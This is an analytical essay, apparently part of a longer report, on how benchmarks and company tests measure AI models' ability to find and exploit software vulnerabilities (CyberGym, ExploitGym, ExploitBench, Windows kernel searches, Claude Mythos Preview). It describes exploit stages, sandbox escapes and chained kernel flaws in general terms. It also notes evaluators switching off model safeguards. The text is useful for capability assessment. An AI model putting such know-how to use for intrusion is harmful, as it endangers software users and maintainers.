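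These adjustments fall far short of explaining the rise from 18% to 83% in under a year. Whatever the harnesses contributed, the rise required much better models. By April 2026, at least on Level 1, models had mostly overcome the difficulty that had stopped GPT-4.1 even when it could see the patch.

### Low scores and refusals

A low score doesn't always mean a model lacks the skill. OpenAI's o4-mini solved only 2.5% of the tasks in the original study, even though it did well on other programming tests. It kept stopping to ask the user for permission to continue, and with no user to answer, the run ended. Wang and colleagues thought its safety training was the likely cause.

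Public models in 2026 have stronger safeguards. Those Anthropic built into Claude Fable 5.1 block some exchanges about cybersecurity but allow the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. CyberGym also requires the agent to write an input that triggers the flaw. If a safeguard blocks that step, the task counts as a failure, just as it would if the model were incapable of it.

Testers can avoid refusals by switching the safeguards off, if the developer lets them. The UK's AI Security Institute did so for the attack simulation in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and it warns that the results don't reflect how the models behave in public use. Anyone reporting a CyberGym score should likewise say whether the safeguards were on. If a recent public model scores unexpectedly low, it is reasonable to suspect refusals, but only the logs or a run without safeguards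 could confirm it. Such a score may be a fair measure of what an ordinary customer can do with the model, but it is a poor measure of what somebody could do with it after getting round the safeguards.

### Why the scale ends before 100%

A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate good models from better ones. This can happen at scores well below 100% if some tasks are faulty.

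Epoch AI judged about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions too vague, close to the 4% in the audit by Wang and colleagues. Epoch therefore treated 95% as a perfect score when it combined CyberGym with other benchmarks. It suspected that even this was too generous, because agents often crash the program through the wrong flaw.

The test makes this mistake easy because its instructions tell the agent to stop once the program crashes. An agent that hits a different flaw therefore stops and scores zero. Epoch AI, citing Anthropic, says that frontier models crash the program in at least 95% of tasks if any flaw counts. If that holds for Mythos Preview, around 12 of the 17 points it missed were crashes from some other flaw. An old version of a program often has several flaws, and which one an agent hits first may be partly luck.

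For anyone interested in discovery, this is a strange way to lose points. Finding a flaw that nobody mentioned is closer to discovery than finding the one in the description, and CyberGym counts it as a failure. (Many of the unlisted flaws will have been known by the time of the test, so they aren't all discoveries either.)

In *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, depthfirst adds a few more causes from its own runs, such as harness limits and descriptions that don't match the patch. The company concludes that a difference between 90% and 95% may reflect tuning a system to the benchmark more than skill.

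TrendAI's 97% is above Epoch AI's ceiling. A vague description makes a task harder but not impossible, and GPT-4.1 solved 3.5% of the tasks without any description. A powerful system that makes many attempts could therefore find the right flaw in some of the faulty tasks. TrendAI's system could also have benefited from tuning, or from answers in its models' training data or on the web. The score alone doesn't show which of these explanations apply.

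Developers have started to move on from CyberGym. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview "mostly saturates" the benchmarks it had used and that it was turning to new flaws in real software. The system card for Claude Opus 5 listed five tests of cyber capability, and CyberGym was not among them. Wang's group has published a successor, CyberGym-E2E, in which agents have to find the flaw as well as prove and patch it.

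### Reproduction as a stand-in for discovery

CyberGym tests reproduction, but people have described it as a test of other things. The newsletter article on Mythos Preview calls it a test of the ability to exploit vulnerabilities, TrendAI compares its tasks to building a targeted exploit, and the wiki page uses it to compare claims about discovery. It doesn't test exploitation, because a model only has to cause a crash. *ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark that does require working exploits, also lists it as not testing exploitation. It is less clear whether CyberGym can stand in for a test of discovery.

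Wang and colleagues conclude that CyberGym is "a reliable proxy for agents' real-world cybersecurity capabilities" because GPT-5 beat GPT-4.1 at reproducing vulnerabilities, by 22.0% to 9.4%, and then found three times as many zero-days in the search of 431 projects. But with only two models, the two tests would produce the same ranking half the time by chance. Supporting the claim properly would take a similar search with five or ten models.

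The first version of the CyberGym paper contains some evidence that the ability to reproduce known flaws and the ability to find new ones don't always rise together. The researchers counted how often agents crashed the patched program, which usually meant that they had hit a flaw nobody had described. With GPT-4.1 as the model, OpenHands did best at reproducing the listed flaws, but two harnesses built for security puzzles did relatively better at triggering unlisted ones. In a test on 300 tasks, turning on thinking improved Claude Sonnet 3.7's reproduction but cut its rate of unlisted crashes by two percentage points. These crashes are an imperfect measure of discovery, since the agents were trying to reproduce the listed flaws, and an agent that follows instructions well will cause fewer unlisted crashes.

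A better argument for using reproduction as a proxy for discovery is that they share a step. To discover a memory error, a model has to suspect a flaw and then prove it by making the program fail. Level 1 tells the model what to suspect and tests whether it can prove it. Heelan's o3 could only suspect flaws, so he had to prove them himself. A model that scores 83% can check most of its own correct suspicions about code of this kind and drop many of the wrong ones. If it also comes up with many plausible suspicions, it will find new flaws.

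So a high score is good evidence that a model can confirm memory errors, but only indirect evidence that it can notice them. It is hardly evidence of skill with logic or permission flaws, which CyberGym leaves out. If a model's score rises from 50% to 80%, maintainers can expect more of its reports to come with a working proof, but they can't infer that it will find 60% more flaws.

Low scores were more misleading than high ones, because in 2025 they could have led readers to conclude that defenders still had plenty of time. GPT-4.1 scored only 9.4%, or 3.5% without descriptions, yet in the same harness it found seven unknown flaws in software that Google's fuzzers had been testing continuously. A success rate of less than half a per cent was enough because the model had 1,748 test programs to try and any flaw counted.

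## Benchmarks that withhold the description, and benchmarks of exploitation

A model's apparent skill at discovery depends on how the test is scored, as it did for GPT-4.1, and every scoring method has a drawback. Testers who use old flaws know the answers, but the model may know them too. A model can't have read about new flaws, but then nobody knows how many it missed. A model may also find a real flaw other than the one the tester had in mind.

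Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published evidence in *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research*. They rate systems by precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, because a maintainer can check every report but nobody can count the flaws a system missed. Precision alone can mislead, since a model that reports one obvious flaw and stops gets a perfect score. In the benchmark *SWE-Test* (2026), agents predict inputs instead of searching for flaws. The task is meant to draw on skills that discovery needs, such as understanding code and learning from failed attempts. It is easier to score but, like reproduction, measures discovery only indirectly.

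### What a program's name is worth

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery or Memorization?*, tested the effect of memory by renaming the programs the agents examined and changing web addresses and other details that might identify them. Their benchmark, AnonVul, has 132 published business-logic flaws, in which a program breaks its own rules about who may do what. In the log-management program Graylog, for example, an ordinary user could create an access token belonging to an administrator. This doesn't cause a crash, so the researchers built a hidden check for each flaw that is triggered only by the forbidden result.

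Claude Opus 4.8 did best of the six agents in the main test, finding the listed flaw in 23% of attempts, each limited to 20 minutes and $5. For 20 of the flaws, the researchers then restored the names and version numbers, without revealing anything about the flaws themselves. The success rate rose from 21% to 41% (from 51 to 98 of 240 attempts).

Only part of that increase is effectively cheating. Knowing the name also helps an agent recall how the program normally works, an advantage that anyone searching for a real zero-day would also have. But in 24% of the attempts with names, the agent drew on what it knew, or thought it knew, about the program's vulnerabilities, which is much less useful against an unpublished flaw. Such knowledge can also mislead the agent. With the name restored, one model spent its time on old flaws in the program Gitea and missed the listed one. The true rate for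 discovery in familiar software probably lies between the two figures.

Other tests have found little sign of memorization. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 19.4% of flaws disclosed before its training data ended and 18.8% of those disclosed afterward. These flaws were memory errors rather than web flaws, which may explain the different result. An agent that remembers which rule a web application breaks has most of the answer, while one that remembers a memory error still has to construct a file that triggers it. Memorization is therefore a more serious objection to high scores on web flaws than to high scores on crashes.

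### Two short lists

*CVE-Bench*, the 2025 set of 40 known web flaws, was an early attempt to test agents on the same tasks with and without a description of the flaw. Without one, an agent succeeds by causing any of the benchmark's eight harmful outcomes. Zhu and colleagues ran three agent designs with OpenAI's GPT-4o, giving each five attempts per task.

The published results are inconsistent. The study's results section reports success on up to 13% of the flaws without the description and 25% with it, but its introduction gives 13% as the best rate with the description. A table of published scores in *CyberEvolver* (2026), a study of agents that revise themselves, lists 10% without it and 12.5% with it. These lower figures are consistent with the introduction and would mean that the description led to only one more success in 40 tasks.

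The AutoGPT agent did better without the description. The researchers found that it sometimes broke in through an easier flaw than the one described, such as a weakness in a login form. *CVE-Bench* gives credit for this, so a description could lower an agent's score by steering it towards a harder target. Much of another agent's success came from a conventional tool that finds and attacks database flaws automatically. The low scores are therefore a poor measure of how well GPT-4o could notice a flaw by itself. An audit later found problems with the original grading, and *CyberEvolver* used a corrected version. Later scores come from different agents, versions and rules, so comparing them doesn't give a reliable trend.

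Lau and colleagues (2026) avoided published flaws in *ZeroDayBench*, in which an agent must find and patch 22 novel critical flaws in open-source code. They tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 and concluded that such models are "not yet capable of autonomously solving our tasks". Galea Curmi and Wilde think even novel flaws only partly solve the problem of models remembering flaws from training, perhaps because a published benchmark can end up in the training data of later models.

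This failure seems hard to reconcile with the real discoveries companies reported at about the same time. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, credits OpenAI's agent Aardvark with ten CVE numbers and Google's Big Sleep with more than 70 flaws in its article *The Rise of Autonomous Vulnerability Research Capabilities in LLMs*.

*ZeroDayBench*'s short task list explains some of the difference. In Wang and colleagues' search of 431 projects, GPT-5 found about one zero-day for every 79 test programs. A model with that success rate would have roughly a three-in-four chance of solving none of 22 tasks, yet it would find dozens of flaws in a few thousand test programs. The comparison is loose, because every task in *ZeroDayBench* contains a flaw and fuzzers had already searched the 431 projects for years.

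The scoring was also stricter, because an agent taking *ZeroDayBench* has to find and repair a particular flaw, whereas Big Sleep could report any flaw it found. Google and OpenAI had also built their agents for this work. The three models' failure was therefore good evidence that they couldn't be relied on to find and fix the flaws in a given program, but weak evidence that attackers couldn't use them to find zero-days.

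### The listed flaw or any flaw

Shi and colleagues' CyberGym-E2E has a much longer list, with 920 old flaws from 139 projects. An agent gets a program's source code and the tools to build it. It has to find a flaw, produce an input that crashes the program, and write a patch that prevents the crash without breaking its normal functions. The task doesn't include a description of the flaw, but it reveals that the code contains a vulnerability and that memory errors are the likely kind. The agent also gets a ready-made test program, which narrows the search.

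In their account, a typical successful run begins with the agent picking keywords out of a vulnerability description. But the instructions they publish for this setting contain no description, so the passage may refer to something else.

The researchers tested models on an initial set of 615 tasks, and later tested newer models on the full 920. Each attempt was limited to $10 and 90 minutes, except in the last row.

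| Model | Tasks | Crashed the program | Also wrote a working patch | Patch also fixed the listed flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 615 | 24.9% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 615 | 30.2% | 20.7% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 615 | 29.6% | 22.6% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 920 | 39.7% | 37.9% | 15.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 920 | 47.4% | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 920 | 67.9% | 65.9% | 22.2% |
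| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 920 | 66.3% | 62.6% | 26.2% |

GPT-5.4 succeeded on 66% of the tasks if any flaw counts, three times the 22% it scored if only the listed flaw counts. The higher figure is a better measure of discovery, because both listed and unlisted flaws are useful to attackers and maintainers. But it doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 discovered some 400 zero-days. The programs were old versions, so maintainers may have since fixed many of the unlisted flaws, and some may be the same mistake causing a different crash.

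Shi and colleagues concluded from the first 615 tasks that discovery was the main obstacle. When they gave Opus 4.5 the crash and asked only for a patch, it succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 19% when it had to find the flaw first. GPT-5.4 succeeded 87% and 66% of the time, respectively. The task sets differ, and the agent gets to choose its flaw only in the harder setting, so comparing these percentages overstates how much the gap has closed. Even so, discovery became a much smaller obstacle within one generation of models. This also helps explain the *ZeroDayBench* result, since Lau and colleagues had tested the older generation.

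Spending limits affected the scores almost as much as the choice of model. Opus 4.5 succeeded on 0.4% of the tasks with a $1 limit, 19% with a $10 limit and 34% with no limit. More than half of its runs with the $10 limit stopped because they reached it, so a low score on such a test may only show that the model is expensive.

### Tests that give the model the flaw

Two benchmarks from May 2026 measure exploitation. Their results are easy to mistake for evidence of discovery because the benchmarks use real flaws in widely used software. The table compares what each one gives the model.

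| Benchmark | What the model gets | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench without descriptions | A running web application | Any of eight harmful outcomes |
| AnonVul | A disguised web application, sometimes with its source code | Breaking the listed rule |
| ZeroDayBench | Source code containing a novel flaw | Finding and patching the flaw |
| CyberGym-E2E | Source code and a test program | A crash and a patch that stops it |
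| ExploitGym | Source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it | Running forbidden code by means of that flaw |
| ExploitBench | Source code, a description of the flaw and its patch | Up to 16 steps, ending in control of the program |

*ExploitGym* tests agents on 898 known flaws, of which 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in Chrome's V8 engine and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent has to prove that it can run unauthorized code by retrieving a secret it could not otherwise reach. A judging agent then reads the record of the run to check that the tested agent used the flaw it was given. With two hours per task, Claude Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the flaws (17%), GPT-5.5 exploited 120 (13%), and Claude Opus 4.6, which had found many real flaws in Firefox, exploited 15.

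The researchers did those runs with both the companies' safeguards and the target software's standard defences switched off. When they turned the software's defences back on and repeated the successful tasks, Mythos Preview's total fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. The totals also can't be treated as scores out of 898, because nobody knows how many of the flaws can be exploited.

Mythos Preview obtained the secret in 69 further tasks, and GPT-5.5 in 90, by exploiting a different flaw from the one supplied. These runs are the most interesting result for discovery, but the headline scores leave them out because the benchmark, like CyberGym, counts them as failures. Usually the agent came across a more useful flaw nearby while studying the supplied one. In a few runs it rejected the supplied flaw as useless and searched the program for another. The researchers note that some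 of these flaws may not have been new to the agents, since the software was old.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) covers less software in more detail. It uses 41 known flaws in the browser engine V8, with the engine's defences left on, and records how far a model gets, not only whether it succeeds. Its 16 steps form five levels: running the faulty code, triggering the flaw, gaining some control over memory inside V8's sandbox (a barrier meant to contain the damage from a flaw), getting past the sandbox, and taking over the program. Automatic checks decide whether the model has completed each step, so the result doesn't depend on the model's own account.

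Each model had three runs per flaw, and the table counts the flaws on which the model's best run reached at least one step of a level.

| Level reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the faulty code | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Triggered the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 |
| Some control inside the sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 |
| Access beyond the sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 |
| Redirected the program | 18 | 1 | 0 |
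| Ran code of its own | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows are separate steps of the top level. GPT-5.5 also ran its own code on one flaw when Lee and Brumley used OpenAI's harness instead of their own.

A pass-or-fail test would have scored GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 at zero, the same as models that could barely trigger the flaws. The levels show that the sandbox, or the work leading up to it, stopped most of the public models. They also show that little of the test concerns discovery. All three models ran the faulty code every time because the patch shows where it is, and Lee and Brumley treat this level as a starting point rather than an achievement, though in a search for zero-days, reaching the faulty code is most of discovery.

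Scores on either benchmark are therefore poor evidence of whether a model can discover vulnerabilities. Opus 4.6's 15 exploits show that a low score doesn't rule out that ability.

### Counting flaws that nobody knew about

The remaining option is to run models on real software and count the confirmed new flaws they find. Irregular did this by accident. Its system was supposed to test how models behave in attacks, but as the company added more realistic programs, the tests found three zero-days. Two were in Soft Serve, a program for hosting code, and one was in QuickJS, which runs JavaScript. Irregular reported them, and the maintainers fixed all three.

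Three flaws is a small sample, but the two in Soft Serve weren't memory errors, the type of flaw behind most of the other evidence for discovery. Irregular doesn't say which models found the flaws, how many programs it tested or how much its staff contributed, so the results show that discovery was possible but not how often it happened.

*Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models on this kind of search under controlled conditions. Its benchmark, DeepBinary, covers 12 components at the core of Windows, in the version Microsoft released in December 2025. Agents get only the compiled program, which is much harder to read than source code, with no internet access and no hint about where to look. Each model could write up to three million tokens per component, and a report counted only if its input crashed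 a fresh copy of Windows. GPT-6 Sol then judged whether the explanation fitted the crash and whether two reports described the same flaw.

GPT-6 Sol served as judge even though it was also the most successful model in the test. However, it rejected all 30 false explanations that the researchers wrote to check its judging, and they corrected only ten of its 334 verdicts in the main comparison. The models found 248 flaws in total, counting a flaw once for each model that found it. GPT-6 Sol found 116, Claude Opus 5 found 56 and Grok 4.7 found 25. The three open-weight models found between 13 and 19 each.

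These totals depend heavily on the budget. After one million tokens per component, GPT-6 Sol had found 51 flaws and Grok 4.7 had found 18. Over the next two million, GPT-6 Sol kept finding new flaws, adding 65, while Grok added only seven. A test that stopped at one million tokens would have missed most of the difference between them.

The choice of target matters even more. Three components that read disk formats accounted for three-quarters of all the finds. GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5 found 17 flaws each in the other nine components, so they would have tied on a benchmark without the disk components, even though one found 116 flaws in total and the other 56. For the same reason, a count from Windows isn't comparable with a count from Firefox or the 431 OSS-Fuzz projects.

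Kim and colleagues also estimated what the models missed. By comparing the program before and after each update, they identified 228 flaws that had been present in the December version of these components and that Microsoft fixed between January and September 2026. Despite their large totals, the seven models together had found only 58 of these, or about a quarter. A defender who had fixed everything the models found would still have been exposed to the other 170. The list of 228 is incomplete because it leaves out flaws that Microsoft hadn't fixed.

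The models often missed flaws in code they had read. For 77 of the 110 finds that still worked on the September version, at least one other model had looked at the faulty function but never reported a flaw there. The number of functions a model read had almost no relation to the number of flaws it found. Searching more code can't replace noticing what is wrong with it and proving it, which a description of the flaw does for the model.

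Those 110 finds came to 70 distinct flaws, and further runs of GPT-6 Sol with different analysis tools brought the total to 146. Kim and colleagues call these zero-days, which is slightly looser than the strict meaning because Microsoft may have known about some of them, although a flaw that survives nine months of updates has no working fix. Most were fairly mild. The judge classified 125 of the 146 as flaws that would leak information or crash the machine, and 21 as flaws that might let an attacker run code or gain higher privileges.

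Only 16 of the 70 flaws in the main comparison were found by more than one model. This overlap is less encouraging for defenders than the one in the earlier search, where GPT-5 found more than half of the flaws GPT-4.1 found. If an attacker uses a different model from the defender, the two may find mostly different flaws, at least in software as large as Windows.

Another disadvantage of counting new flaws is that the test is hard to repeat. Once maintainers fix what one model found, the next model searches a program with fewer easy flaws, and it may find fewer even if it is better. Kim and colleagues avoid this by giving every model the same old version of Windows. But Microsoft keeps publishing fixes for that version, and later models may learn from them. The researchers estimate that up to 27 of the 248 finds could already reflect a fix that was public before the model's training ended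 or its weights came out. They designed the benchmark so that others can move it to a newer version of Windows, but scores from the two versions won't be directly comparable.

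## February to September 2026: models that find flaws, then models that also exploit them

Companies can learn what a new model can find by running it on current software and counting the results, without a repeatable test. Anthropic and OpenAI did this with their latest models in 2026. In February, Anthropic had a model that found hundreds of serious flaws but could exploit almost none of them. By April, it had one that could both find and exploit flaws. In September, OpenAI announced that one of its models had reached the top level of the company's risk framework.

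### Claude Opus 4.6 finds flaws it can't exploit

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In the report on the GIF library flaw, the company's staff said the model had found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software. By comparison, Big Sleep, Heelan's experiment and DARPA's final had together produced fewer than 50 unknown flaws of any severity in late 2024 and 2025. Carlini and colleagues later wrote that Opus 4.6 had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked, including web applications, cryptography libraries and the Linux kernel.

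The figure of 500 is Anthropic's own. The 112 bugs it sent to Firefox's makers are a smaller result but a firmer one, because all of them were real. (Not every bug is a vulnerability, so 112 may overstate the danger to Firefox's users.)

Anthropic then had Opus 4.6 try several hundred times to turn flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits. The model succeeded twice. Its success rate at writing exploits on its own was also close to zero in Anthropic's other internal tests. In March the company called the model "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them".

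Opus 4.6 found hundreds of flaws but got stuck trying to exploit them. In 2024, Fang and colleagues had concluded nearly the opposite about GPT-4, which exploited most flaws described to it but found few by itself.

Much of the reversal, though, comes from the difference in the software tested. The 2024 flaws were mostly in web applications, which are much easier to exploit than a browser. GPT-4 would almost certainly have failed to exploit Firefox, and Opus 4.6 would probably have exploited most of the flaws in the 2024 set. By 2026, models had become good enough at discovery to find flaws in software where exploitation was the harder step.

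Defenders could no longer hope that models would fail to find flaws in browsers and operating systems, but they could still hope that the flaws would be very hard to exploit. Michael Leland of the security company Island told Axios in October that defenders had always relied on "the gap between 'vulnerable' and 'exploitable'" to give them time to patch. A model like Opus 4.6 suited them well, since maintainers can fix flaws without exploiting them.

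Even in March, this protection was weaker than the scores suggest, because the tests measured the model working alone. Carlini and colleagues mention that an outside research company got Opus 4.6 to exploit a serious flaw in the operating system FreeBSD with human guidance. Skilled attackers could do the same, so the model's weakness mainly held back people who couldn't have written the exploit themselves.

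### From 2 exploits to 181

The weakness lasted about a month after Anthropic described it. On 7 April the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model offered only to selected companies and open-source developers through a programme called Project Glasswing. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the Firefox experiment, Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times, compared with two for Opus 4.6. In 29 further attempts it gained control of the processor's registers, an important step towards an exploit.

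Anthropic says only that Opus 4.6 made "several hundred" attempts. If that means between 300 and 900, and Mythos Preview made as many, then Mythos Preview succeeded in 20% to 60% of its attempts and Opus 4.6 in less than 1%, so the difference is large on any plausible reading.

The experiment did not test discovery, because Opus 4.6 had already found the flaws and Firefox's makers had already patched them. The figure of 181 counts successful attempts, and a few easily exploited flaws could account for many of them. The target was a test program that imitated one part of Firefox, without the sandbox or the browser's other layers of defence, so none of these exploits could have taken over a user's computer on its own.

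Anthropic says it didn't train the model specifically to do this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the improvement to general progress in writing code, reasoning and working without supervision. If they are right, leaving security exercises out of training won't prevent the skill from emerging, and any developer whose general models improve enough should expect them to acquire it.

### Five tiers of crash

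A second internal test measures both discovery and exploitation. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about a thousand projects from Google's OSS-Fuzz. Each model gets one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where outside data can enter a program. Anthropic grades the worst crash from each run on five tiers, from a basic crash at tier 1 to complete control over what the program does next at tier 5.

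| Worst crash at an entry point | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 and 2 | about 250 to 275 | 595 |
| Tiers 3 and 4 | 1 | a handful |
| Tier 5, complete control | 0 | 10 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model, did about as well as Opus 4.6. The ten programs that Mythos Preview took over were fully patched, so the flaws it used were presumably zero-days.

Mythos Preview caused crashes at just under 9% of the entry points, a little over twice the roughly 4% for the older Opus 4.6. This is a rough measure of discovery, since several entry points can lead to the same flaw and a subtle flaw counts no more than an obvious one. Still, the increase is modest compared with the change at the top of the scale.

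Mythos Preview was very probably better than Opus 4.6 at exploiting a typical flaw, or at picking out the flaws worth exploiting, as well as at finding flaws. It reached tier 5, complete control, in about 1.6% of the cases where it caused a crash. Opus 4.6 had fewer crashes to work with, but at the same rate it would still have managed about four takeovers. It managed none, a result with a 1% to 2% chance at that rate.

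The 1.6% also puts the Firefox figure in perspective. With one run at each entry point, even Mythos Preview achieved full control in fewer than 2% of its crashes.

Opus 4.6's crash rate was also not far above that of GPT-5, which had caused crashes in 3.2% of the test programs in Wang and colleagues' earlier search of OSS-Fuzz projects. The two searches used different projects, budgets and harnesses, and maintainers had fixed some of the easy flaws in between, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. But they suggest that hundreds of flaws were found in early 2026 in good part because Anthropic searched so many places.

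### A 27-year-old flaw and the price of finding it

Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system best known for its security and often used in firewalls and other network equipment. The flaw is in the code that tracks which pieces of a transmission have arrived, and it involves two mistakes. The first, usually harmless, is a missing check on a number that comes in over the network. The second is in code that ordinary traffic never reaches. A stranger can combine them with an arithmetic overflow to crash the machine remotely.

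Crashing a machine is less serious than taking it over, but a company whose firewall keeps crashing may lose its network. The flaw is also the kind that fuzzers miss, because a random input would have to satisfy two conditions that seem contradictory.

The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but Anthropic had no way of knowing beforehand which run would find it. The whole search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost just under $20,000. Carlini and colleagues say that the $50 figure makes sense only with hindsight.

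The gap between these prices shows how much it helps to know which file contains the flaw. The runs started from different files, which the model had ranked by how likely they were to contain one. An attacker who already knew the right file could have skipped nearly all of that work and paid roughly a four-hundredth of the price.

But the $20,000 search also produced several dozen less serious findings. If there were about 40, each cost at most $500, compared with roughly $4,500 per flaw in DARPA's final, eight months earlier. DARPA's figure includes patches, and Anthropic's findings may include minor flaws, so the cost per flaw probably fell less than ninefold.

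FFmpeg, a media program that Big Sleep had also searched, gave a similar result. Several hundred runs cost about $10,000 and found a 16-year-old flaw in the code for H.264, one of the most common video formats, along with several others. The original mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010, when somebody reorganised the code around it. Researchers have written papers about fuzzing such media software, but neither their tools nor any human reader had caught the flaw.

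By June, Anthropic was clearly no longer the only company that could find flaws in well-defended software. That month The Hacker News (2026) listed vulnerabilities that OpenAI had announced, including 34 in FreeBSD, and 15 in Chrome's V8 engine and Apple's Safari browser that OpenAI called exploitable. The list also included a 23-year-old flaw in another part of OpenBSD's kernel. Anthropic may have missed this flaw in its thousand runs on OpenBSD, or the flaw may have been among its several dozen unpublished findings.

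### What Mythos Preview could and couldn't exploit

Carlini and colleagues write that Mythos Preview can find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and browser when a user tells it to. That is true of some flaws in each, but far from all. The table shows how far the model got with the flaws they describe.

| Software | What Mythos Preview found | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | A 17-year-old flaw open to anyone on the network | Complete control, without help |
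| Linux kernel, from an account on the machine | Flaws that are weak alone | Complete control in nearly a dozen cases, by combining two to four flaws |
| Major browsers | Flaws in each | Working exploits, some of which staff helped to make more severe |
| OpenBSD | The 27-year-old flaw | A crash from a distance |
| FFmpeg | The 16-year-old flaw | A crash; Anthropic thinks an exploit would be difficult |
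| A virtual machine monitor | A way to write into the host computer's memory | No working exploit |
| Linux kernel, over a network | Several memory errors | No working exploit after several thousand scans |

A virtual machine monitor is software that lets one computer run several customers' systems and keeps them apart. This one was written in a language meant to prevent memory errors. Such languages still let programmers turn off the protection where code has to work directly with hardware, and the flaw was in one of those places. Anthropic didn't name the product because its makers hadn't yet fixed the flaw.

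The FreeBSD flaw is the strongest case of a model finding and exploiting a vulnerability on its own. Mythos Preview scanned hundreds of files over several hours, found the flaw and wrote an exploit that gives anyone who can reach a file server complete control of it. The mistake closely resembles the one in the photo viewer. The program checks the length of incoming data before copying it into a reserved space, but the check allows far more data than the space can hold.

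The flaw was also lucky for an attacker, because the usual defences against this kind of mistake happened not to cover that code. Anthropic's staff say they might have dismissed the flaw as impossible to exploit from the source code alone, and that only the working exploit showed otherwise. A maintainer who ranks flaws by reading the code could make the same error. This weakens the earlier argument that defenders can do without exploits, since they may need one to decide which flaw to patch first, even if they can write the patch without it.

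The models' results against defences depended on the kind of defence. Carlini and colleagues distinguish barriers that block an attack from measures that only make it tedious. Thousands of copies of a model will keep going through tedious work that a person might abandon after a week. The failures to exploit the Linux kernel over a network are evidence that layered defences can still stop a model, but weaker evidence that they will stop the next one.

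Known flaws also became easier to exploit. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 published Linux kernel flaws from 2024 and 2025. The model picked 40 that looked usable, and more than half of its attempts to exploit those succeeded. One of the more difficult exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000. In a few cases the model referred to published accounts of how to exploit the flaw, so memory may have helped it, but an attacker using the same model would have the same help. Organisations that patch slowly are exposed to such attacks whether or not models can find new flaws.

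According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening to find a way to take over a system remotely, and had a complete exploit by morning. A year earlier, the NCSC had expected only skilled groups to get such help with zero-days. Engineers at an AI company aren't typical beginners, and these had a harness their coworkers had already built, but they didn't need the scarce skill that the NCSC had assumed was necessary.

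### Thousands of flaws that outsiders couldn't check

Besides the flaws in the table, Carlini and colleagues say they had thousands of others that they rated high or critical in severity. They could describe hardly any, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found, and publishing details of the rest would have helped attackers exploit them.

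The larger number rests mainly on a sample. Anthropic hired security professionals to check reports by hand before sending them on. By April they had reviewed 198, and their severity rating matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and was within one level in 98%. From this Anthropic estimated that it had found more than a thousand further critical flaws and several thousand high-severity ones.

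If the 198 reports were typical, the rate of exact agreement would be between about 84% and 93%. They probably weren't typical, because Anthropic sends reviewers the most severe findings first, after another copy of the model has filtered out unreal and unimportant ones. The most severe flaws may be easier to judge than the rest. Reviewers would also have agreed with the model more often if they saw its rating before giving their own. The sample makes it very likely that there were many serious flaws, but the specific figure in the thousands is an extrapolation.

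Most of the publicly discussed finds are memory errors, which a sanitizer can confirm. Mythos Preview also produced reports of logic flaws, including ways to log in without a password, ways for strangers to make themselves administrators, and weaknesses in widely used cryptography libraries. If these reports are correct, they matter a great deal for the question of discovery, because fuzzers can hardly look for such flaws and most earlier evidence about models left them out. Carlini and colleagues concede that they can't check these reports nearly as reliably as those of memory errors. One of the reported flaws, a critical one that let an attacker bypass certificate checks, became public on the day of the announcement. Developers hadn't fixed any of the flaws reported in web applications by then.

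Anthropic also had the model search commercial programs whose source code isn't public. The model reconstructed plausible source code from the finished program, then looked for flaws in both the reconstruction and the program itself. It reportedly found ways to take control of smartphones and to gain higher privileges on desktop systems. None of these flaws had a patch in April either.

Anthropic published hashes of some of its unpublished reports and exploits so that outsiders could hold it to its claims. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Nobody can work back from it to the file, but anyone who later receives the file can check that it matches. Anthropic promised to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers, so anything it had reported by 7 April was due by 20 August. A matching hash proves that Anthropic had the document in April,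 but readers still have to examine the document to judge whether the flaw is real and serious.

Maintainers' patches are better evidence, but they came slowly. The 75 serious flaws that maintainers had fixed by 22 May are enough to show that the finds were not mostly imaginary, but they are a small part of the thousands. The total number of flaws disclosed in 2026 doesn't help to confirm the rest, because it includes flaws found without AI. That total passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than twice the figure for 2025, as Hendrix and Faler note in *Bugmageddon?* (2026).

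Big Sleep found its SQLite flaw in 2024, and in May 2025 o3 found a flaw in the Linux kernel that depended on the timing of two connections. Carlini and colleagues therefore overstate the limits of earlier models when they write that models had been unable to find any nontrivial vulnerability until some months before. Mythos Preview improved on these earlier systems in scale, independence and, above all, exploitation.

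### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

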